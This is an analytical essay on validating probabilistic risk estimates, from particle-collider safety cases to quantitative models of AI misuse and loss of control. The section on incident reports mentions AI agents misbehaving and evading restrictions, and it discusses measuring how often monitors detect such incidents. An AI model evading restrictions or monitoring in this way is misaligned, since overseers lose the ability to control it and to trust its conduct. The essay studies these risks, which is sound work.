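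Shared causes have defeated real backups. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel. Each checked its own health, and the aircraft used the one with the better result. That computer was sending correct commands to the pumps, but a fault kept them from reaching the data bus. An independent device also measured the fuel and could raise an alarm, but the warning system blocked it unless both computers had failed. A single design mistake about how to judge a computer's health disabled both the fuel control and the alarm meant to back it up. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

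### The chance that the argument is wrong

C allows for a mistake in reasoning that no part of the calculation represents. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same idea to estimates of global catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A, from here on, the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated P(X given A), but the public wants to know P(X):

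P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. For a claimed risk of 1 in 10, the same doubt would change almost nothing.

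Ord and colleagues offer some evidence that 1 in 1,000 is not too high for P(not A). One statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of doses wrong, although they have every reason to be careful. Experts also make errors of physics when the stakes are high. In 1954, American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. These rates are only rough guides, since many errors leave a paper's conclusion intact and a safety report gets more checking than most papers. But an assessor relying on a figure of one in a billion would need a flaw rate far below any of these, or a good reason to think that a flaw would be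 harmless.

For the protection system, θ corresponds to P(A). If the assessor is wrong, the test demands handled without failure still limit how unreliable the system is likely to be, because a very unreliable system would have failed in testing. There may be no such tests for a catastrophe that has never happened, in which case only further argument can limit P(X given not A).

### The particle colliders

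Ord and colleagues tested their approach on fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One team used this to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the team had calculated.

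The arguments did contain mistakes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that another team, under one set of assumptions, put the risk below 1 in 5,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis, the team changed the limit to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew the remark. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case had ignored survivorship bias. They corrected for it and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year. Repairing the flaw revealed no danger, so P(not A) can be quite high while P(X given not A) stays low.

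The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was black holes. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths, and a catastrophe would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of catastrophe, P(X), must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no argument for a figure that low and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis, notes that one of the physicists behind the report had spoken of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. It concludes that the upper limit on the risk comes mostly from the chance that the assessment is flawed.

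### Is the second term only a guess?

The result depends heavily on P(X given not A), and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use. If the value in the first example were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be 2 in a billion, only double the report's figure and 500 times lower than before. Ord and colleagues argue that even crude values change how one should read the report, and that their LHC calculation does not need a value. In that calculation, they work out how low the value must be for the risk to be acceptable, and leave the experiment's defenders to argue that it is that low.

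This reply works against anyone who takes the figure of one in a billion at face value, because that assumes the second term is negligible. But that does not make one in a million the right estimate. If a safety argument fails, the assessor is left with whatever risk seemed reasonable without it, because a flaw in the argument is not evidence of danger. Ord and colleagues come close to this position when they answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. They say there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. A critic of the LHC therefore has to show that the feared mechanism is more plausible than any by which a pencil could destroy the world, and hypotheses about stable black holes at least give physicists something to investigate.

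Another objection is that a flaw might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. That is fair for a moderate estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

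### Two arguments with one assumption

A second argument can reduce the doubt that comes from the chance that the first is flawed. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and either one, if sound, would establish that the risk of catastrophe is 1 in a billion. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe if both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about 2 in a billion.

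Now suppose that a tenth of each argument's possible flaws lie in an assumption that both use. The chance that both fail is then

0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0009² = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000,

and the total risk is about 1 in 10 million. The second argument has reduced the risk tenfold, when independence would have promised 500-fold. The shared assumption does to the arguments what the flood did to the two channels, and improving the parts that they do not share would make almost no difference.

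Proof and testing can share an assumption. If engineers prove a program correct against a written specification and judge its test results by the same specification, a mistake in the specification will pass both checks. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake that causes failure on 1 demand in 10, it adds 1 in 1,000 to the expected failure probability. That is about 25 times the limit that θ = 0.9 and 1,000 clean demands seemed to support. Bishop and colleagues note that a 1996 British defence standard recommended arguments with two separate "legs" but gave no guidance on how much confidence the second leg adds.

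The LHC report used three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced any dangerous ones on Earth. If they were stable and neutral, those that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The first two arguments rely on current theories of black holes, so one error in those theories might undermine both. The third also needs theory to calculate how fast a black hole would grow inside a star, but the result can be compared with the observed ages of stars, which do not depend on whether black holes evaporate.

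## Validating models of catastrophic AI risk

There are no observed AI catastrophes to check a model against, yet regulators have begun to ask for models of one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, calls on signatories that develop the most advanced models to carry out both risk modelling and risk estimation. It covers risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that specialists do not agree on what they are.

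Developers mostly measure what their AI systems can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk in itself. A risk model must also include the steps that lead from the capability to the harm and a probability for each step.

### From a capability to a harm

The most detailed published method comes from SaferAI, a French research organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a product:

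expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

If 100 criminal groups each try 10 attacks a year, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed and each success costs 500,000 dollars, the expected harm is 10 million dollars a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the harm would be about five times as large.

The modellers first estimate each factor without AI, using crime statistics and past cases. (Loss of control has no such baseline, because it cannot happen without AI.) They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain benchmark tasks. To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, they divide it into steps and multiply their probabilities, as on one branch of an event tree.

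In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. According to the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm from seven of the nine.

The nine scenarios are a small sample of the 560 combinations of attacker, target and technique that the methodology paper's categories allow, and the selection favoured attacks that were already common. Each step can also have a "leak" probability, which stands for routes to success that the model omits, but the modellers set it to zero for simplicity. Both the selection of scenarios and the zero leak probability lower the total.

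The method also handles catastrophes badly, as its developers acknowledge. It relies on experts' estimates of average damage, and averages are hard to judge when a few events dominate them. If 999 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $10 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will estimate $1 million. The developers recommend modelling the extreme cases separately.

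Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, cover a wider range of risks in less numerical detail. Their assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, trace how each could lead to harm, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. They estimate probabilities only to within broad bands, such as an order of magnitude, using the formula

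P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

Wisakanto and colleagues explain why the methods of nuclear engineering do not transfer directly to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network that way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

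### Five steps with a common cause

Most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Capabilities tend to improve together. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection.

Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a probability of 0.1. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the AI system has some strong general capability, such as reliable long-term planning. With it, every step has a probability of 0.55, and without it, 0.05. Each step still has an average probability of

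0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1,

but the chance that all five succeed is

0.1 × 0.55⁵ + 0.9 × 0.05⁵ = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

That is 500 times the first answer, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the capability exists. Broad bands do not protect against this error because it spans almost three orders of magnitude.

In the cyber models, Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the example, the probabilities for the second to fifth steps are 0.325, 0.515, 0.547 and 0.550 when each takes every earlier success into account, and the product for all five steps is again 1 in 200. An expert who considers only the step immediately before will give 0.325 each time, which lowers the product to 1 in 900.

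The SaferAI models also use separate estimates for each benchmark score. This helps if the score shows whether the AI has the capability, because the five steps in the example are independent once the modeller knows that. The probability that all five succeed is then about 1 in 20 with the capability and 1 in 3.2 million without it. But a benchmark score doesn't measure the attacker's skill or the weakness of the target's defences, which also affect several steps at once. More people will probably attempt attacks if attacks become more likely to succeed, and the models leave out this effect too.

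### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

A Bayesian network can represent a common cause directly. It is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it influences, and a table of probabilities for each variable. In the five-step example, the modeller would draw an arrow from "strong capability" to every step.

Investigators can then update the network from partial evidence. If they see the first step succeed, the probability that the strong capability exists rises from 10 to 55 per cent. After a second success it rises to 93 per cent, and the estimates for the remaining steps rise accordingly.

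*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when a system has become too dangerous to release. Most companies define that point with words like "meaningful" or "significant", which readers can interpret differently. A few use numbers. The AI company Magic, for example, set a threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks.

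In a network, a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes requires up to 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and data exist for few of them. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poor at representing contests in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

Jackson and colleagues suggest validating a network with tests adapted from psychology. A reviewer would ask whether the arrows match known sequences of attack, whether specialists find the model plausible, whether it omits important variables and whether its results agree with those of simulated attacks. These are mostly structure checks. The reviewer would also check the model's predictions by giving it only earlier data and seeing whether it would have predicted later incidents.

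They suggest two incidents from 2025 for this purpose. In one, a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, the reviewer would also need to include periods and targets without such attacks.

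### Asking experts for the numbers

Because data are so scarce, most of the probabilities come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining them from specialists. SaferAI used the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and privately revise their estimates, which the analysts combine.

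The analysts keep each expert's answers together as a set when combining them, which matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives every step in a five-step chain a probability of 0.15, and another gives 0.05. Averaging the two at each step and then multiplying gives 1 in 100,000, while multiplying each expert's figures first and then averaging the results gives about 1 in 26,000.

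The procedure takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom agreed to take part, and each had to make about 50 sets of estimates for a single model. The results included some obvious slips. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure for attackers without it.

For the other eight models, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity specialists. On the model that human experts also estimated, its probabilities were within 6 per cent of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. In two scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI reduced the risk, partly because their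 ranges were narrower than the baseline's and left out the high values that had raised its average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

SaferAI also tested one of the human reviewers by giving them twelve baseline probabilities, three of which the researchers had falsified and supported with invented reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one attentive reviewer could spot errors of that size, and nobody knew the true values of the other nine.

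The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts more directly. Analysts add questions whose answers they know and the experts do not, and give more weight to experts who answer these well. For each question, an expert gives the three values that they think the answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about 1 true answer should fall in the lowest band, 9 in each of the middle two and 1 in the highest.

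Write s for the share of answers that fell in a band and p for the share expected. The mismatch is

2 × 20 × the sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four bands,

and the calibration score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. An expert whose answers fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. One whose answers fall 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores 0.00014, because half the answers lay outside ranges that should have contained 90 per cent of them. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. An expert therefore can't gain much by stating narrow ranges that turn out to be wrong.

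SaferAI gave its experts equal weight. Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on test questions, would improve on this if skill at those questions carried over to the real ones. That is plausible when engineers answer questions about similar valves and pumps, but much less certain when the test questions concern next year and the real one concerns a catastrophe that has never happened.

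### Checks that do not need a catastrophe

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who identified validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. The catastrophes being modeled have not occurred, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for a catastrophe to test the models would defeat their purpose. The paper proposes several partial remedies.

One way to check a model of catastrophic AI risk is to test its stability, using sensitivity analysis or Shapley values, which divide a total change among the factors that caused it. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and makes each attempt eight times as likely to succeed, the harm rises 16-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the higher success rate accounts for three quarters of that rise. If the ranking of factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at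 least internally consistent.

Consistency is an easy test to pass, and the version of the five-step model that treats the steps as independent would pass it. Doubling the probability of any one step doubles the answer from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000, and all five steps always matter equally. But if the steps share a cause, the answer is still hundreds of times too low.

Another remedy is to list every assumption with its evidence, and to review the model when one fails. In its estimates for current AI, for example, SaferAI assumed that systems could complete 55 per cent of the tasks on one cybersecurity benchmark and 12.5 per cent on another, the state of the art in October 2025. It also assumed that attackers could get around the AI's safeguards and that defenders would not improve. A new AI model, a new kind of attack or a better defence should each prompt a review. Checking the list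 can show that an estimate is out of date, but it cannot confirm that the estimate was accurate in the first place.

The workshop participants also favoured running several models with different structures. Two models may give different estimates of the damage from an attack but the same result for which defence would reduce it most, and a government choosing between defences needs only that result. The matching result is weaker evidence if both models omit the same common cause.

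Controlled studies of single steps are the partial remedy that gives the strongest evidence, because researchers can compare an estimate with a measurement. However, they do not test how the steps combine. In the five-step example, a researcher who studied each step separately, averaging over systems with and without the strong capability, would measure 0.1 every time. All five results would agree with the model that gives 1 in 100,000. To detect the common cause, the researcher would have to test the same systems on several steps and check whether the same ones kept succeeding.

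### A laboratory test of one step

A 2025 trial allows such a comparison. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work relevant to reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks within eight weeks, so it included any dependence between the tasks, which studying each task alone would miss.

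The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) before they were known. The table combines those results with the forecasts that Parry, Williams and colleagues reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

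| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

These forecasts are the kind of estimate that goes into a complete risk model, not outputs of one. The forecast of 27 per cent was clearly wrong. If it had been right, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about 1 in a million. The other group's result is compatible with its forecast of 12 per cent, which gives a 9 per cent chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people.

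A risk model often needs the ratio between the groups, which the trial measured much less precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 implied by the two median forecasts. The trial is therefore evidence against a fivefold benefit but can't exclude a doubling. It would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

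Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that language models probably had no large effect, but it found signs of modest help with individual tasks. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80 per cent of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63 per cent of those without. That difference is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers compared several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a difference by chance.

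The trial also casts doubt on estimates based on benchmarks. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. A modeller who assumed that novices' laboratory performance would improve as much would have overestimated the gain.

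All this concerns language models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The forecasters expected a success rate with AI of 7 per cent if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent if it did so in 2030. Murray and colleagues preferred benchmarks for SaferAI's models partly because studies with human participants are slow and expensive and soon go out of date.

Even if this step were measured exactly, estimating the rest of the chain would still require judgement. The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Their median was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.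 The new median was 0.2 per cent. For a hypothetical later trial in which AI multiplied the success rate by five, their median was 0.7 per cent, but no data support that conversion from laboratory skill to outbreaks.

Giving more weight to accurate forecasters, as in Cooke's method, would still have left the outbreak risk uncertain. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial had originally given a median risk of 0.18 per cent, not far below that of the whole group. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent.

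*Forecasting Social Science* examined 66 projects with known results and found that forecasters overestimated the effects of interventions on average, although their forecasts did help to predict which effects would be larger. Experts have also underestimated AI, so this finding does not justify reducing every expert estimate of AI's effects.

### How the tournament's forecasters have scored

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. Some questions concerned the next few years and others the rest of the century. The answers to 38 of its 172 questions are now known, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the forecasters had assigned to what happened in AI:

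| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes all depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they were independent, they would together have been about 65 times as probable under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The Olympiad result alone was only 3.7 times as probable.

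The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and such outcomes provide little evidence about a forecaster's skill.

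The long-term forecasts differed far more. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, in which participants had incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

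The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk, including the risk from AI. The specialists did better on AI progress, but the data don't support favoring their views on long-term risk for that reason.

The results do bear on one part of the long-term question, whether a capability will exist, which is one of the three parts of the formula of Wisakanto and colleagues. They suggest that many forecasters' estimates of that part were too low. A superforecaster might have reached 0.4 per cent by giving a dangerous capability a 10 per cent chance of arriving and a catastrophe a 4 per cent chance if it did. Raising the first figure to 30 per cent would triple the total to 1.2 per cent. The mathematics scores are not evidence about whether the 4 per cent was right, and the laboratory trial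 is a reason to doubt that benchmark results translate quickly into harm.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such probabilities at all. Insurers estimate risk from past frequencies, but human extinction from AI has no precedent, nor any event similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid using the laws of motion, but no comparable theory exists for AI and society. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on events that are rare or unique. Putting a number on that judgement, they say, makes speculation look like measurement.

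They also argue that governments owe people a justification for costly restrictions, and that not everyone can be expected to accept a forecaster's intuition as one. They prefer policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

The tournament's results support much of this. Participants disagreed by a factor of about eight on the risk of extinction, and their short-term scores gave no reason to prefer one side. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to act on some view of the risk. If it rejects a precaution because the danger is unproven, it is judging the danger too small to justify the precaution, and that judgement is no easier to verify. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* makes a related objection to a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, disputing that one can separate out "speculative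 risk" and then give it low priority.

Numerical predictions also make some mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks. If the damage does not rise, the modellers have to explain why, whereas a prediction of a "significant" rise is hard to refute. This argument works for frequent harms such as cybercrime, but much less well for extinction.

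Whether the estimates are too unreliable to use depends on the decision. Suppose a safety rule would cut the annual chance of a trillion-dollar outbreak by a tenth. If the rule costs 5 million dollars a year, it pays for itself as long as that chance is at least 0.005 per cent, and three quarters of the forecasters in the Active Site survey thought it was. If the rule costs a billion dollars a year, the chance has to be at least 1 per cent, and only about a quarter of them thought it was that high. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept the kind of policy the cheap rule represents. Their objection is strongest for the expensive rule, because that decision depends on which forecasters are right.

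### Incident reports as precursors

Incidents that stopped short of a catastrophe might provide a better record. Public databases such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker collect reports of them, and AI companies publish some cases themselves.

Incident reports are useful for finding gaps in a model's structure. A reviewer can check whether the model includes the sequence of events that led to each incident. If it does not, the model is incomplete, as the nuclear regulator's models were when they failed to capture some precursors. Reviewers can do this without estimating how often such incidents happen.

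Estimating how often AI agents misbehave requires knowing their exposure, such as the number of tasks they performed, as well as the number of cases. Suppose a company publishes 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from the same two months. If these were a complete count of independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number would be about 11 to 30. But the rate would be about 2 per million if the agents had performed 10 million tasks, and about 2 per billion if they had performed 10 billion. The cases may be concentrated in two months because the agents became less reliable, more people used them, or the company searched the logs more thoroughly.

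To turn the cases into rates, an analyst would need the number of tasks or hours for each month and each version of the agent, and a record of what the agents had permission to do. An agent that can only read files has fewer opportunities to cause harm than one that can delete them. The analyst would also need a fixed rule for what counts as an incident and an estimate of how many incidents the company misses. The company could estimate how many it misses by planting known examples of misbehaviour in its logs. If its monitors found half of the planted examples, 19 detected cases would suggest about 38 in total.

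Selective reporting makes the incident record harder to use. Jackson and colleagues warn that developers may highlight their successes and leave out failures. They add that incident records often omit which tools or capabilities the AI used, and that common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. A company that investigates carefully and publishes everything can therefore look more dangerous than one that does neither.

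Precursor analysis also needs the probability that each incident would have become a catastrophe. For an incident in which an AI agent evades a restriction, an analyst would have to take that probability from one of the risk models described above, so errors in the model would affect the result, as they do in nuclear power.

Better reporting would remove some of these problems. Workshop participants cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which airline staff can use without reporting directly to the regulator, and proposed legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith. New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents from January 2027. A legal duty gives companies less freedom to choose which cases to publish, but regulators could calculate an incident rate only if companies also had to report how much their systems had been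 used.
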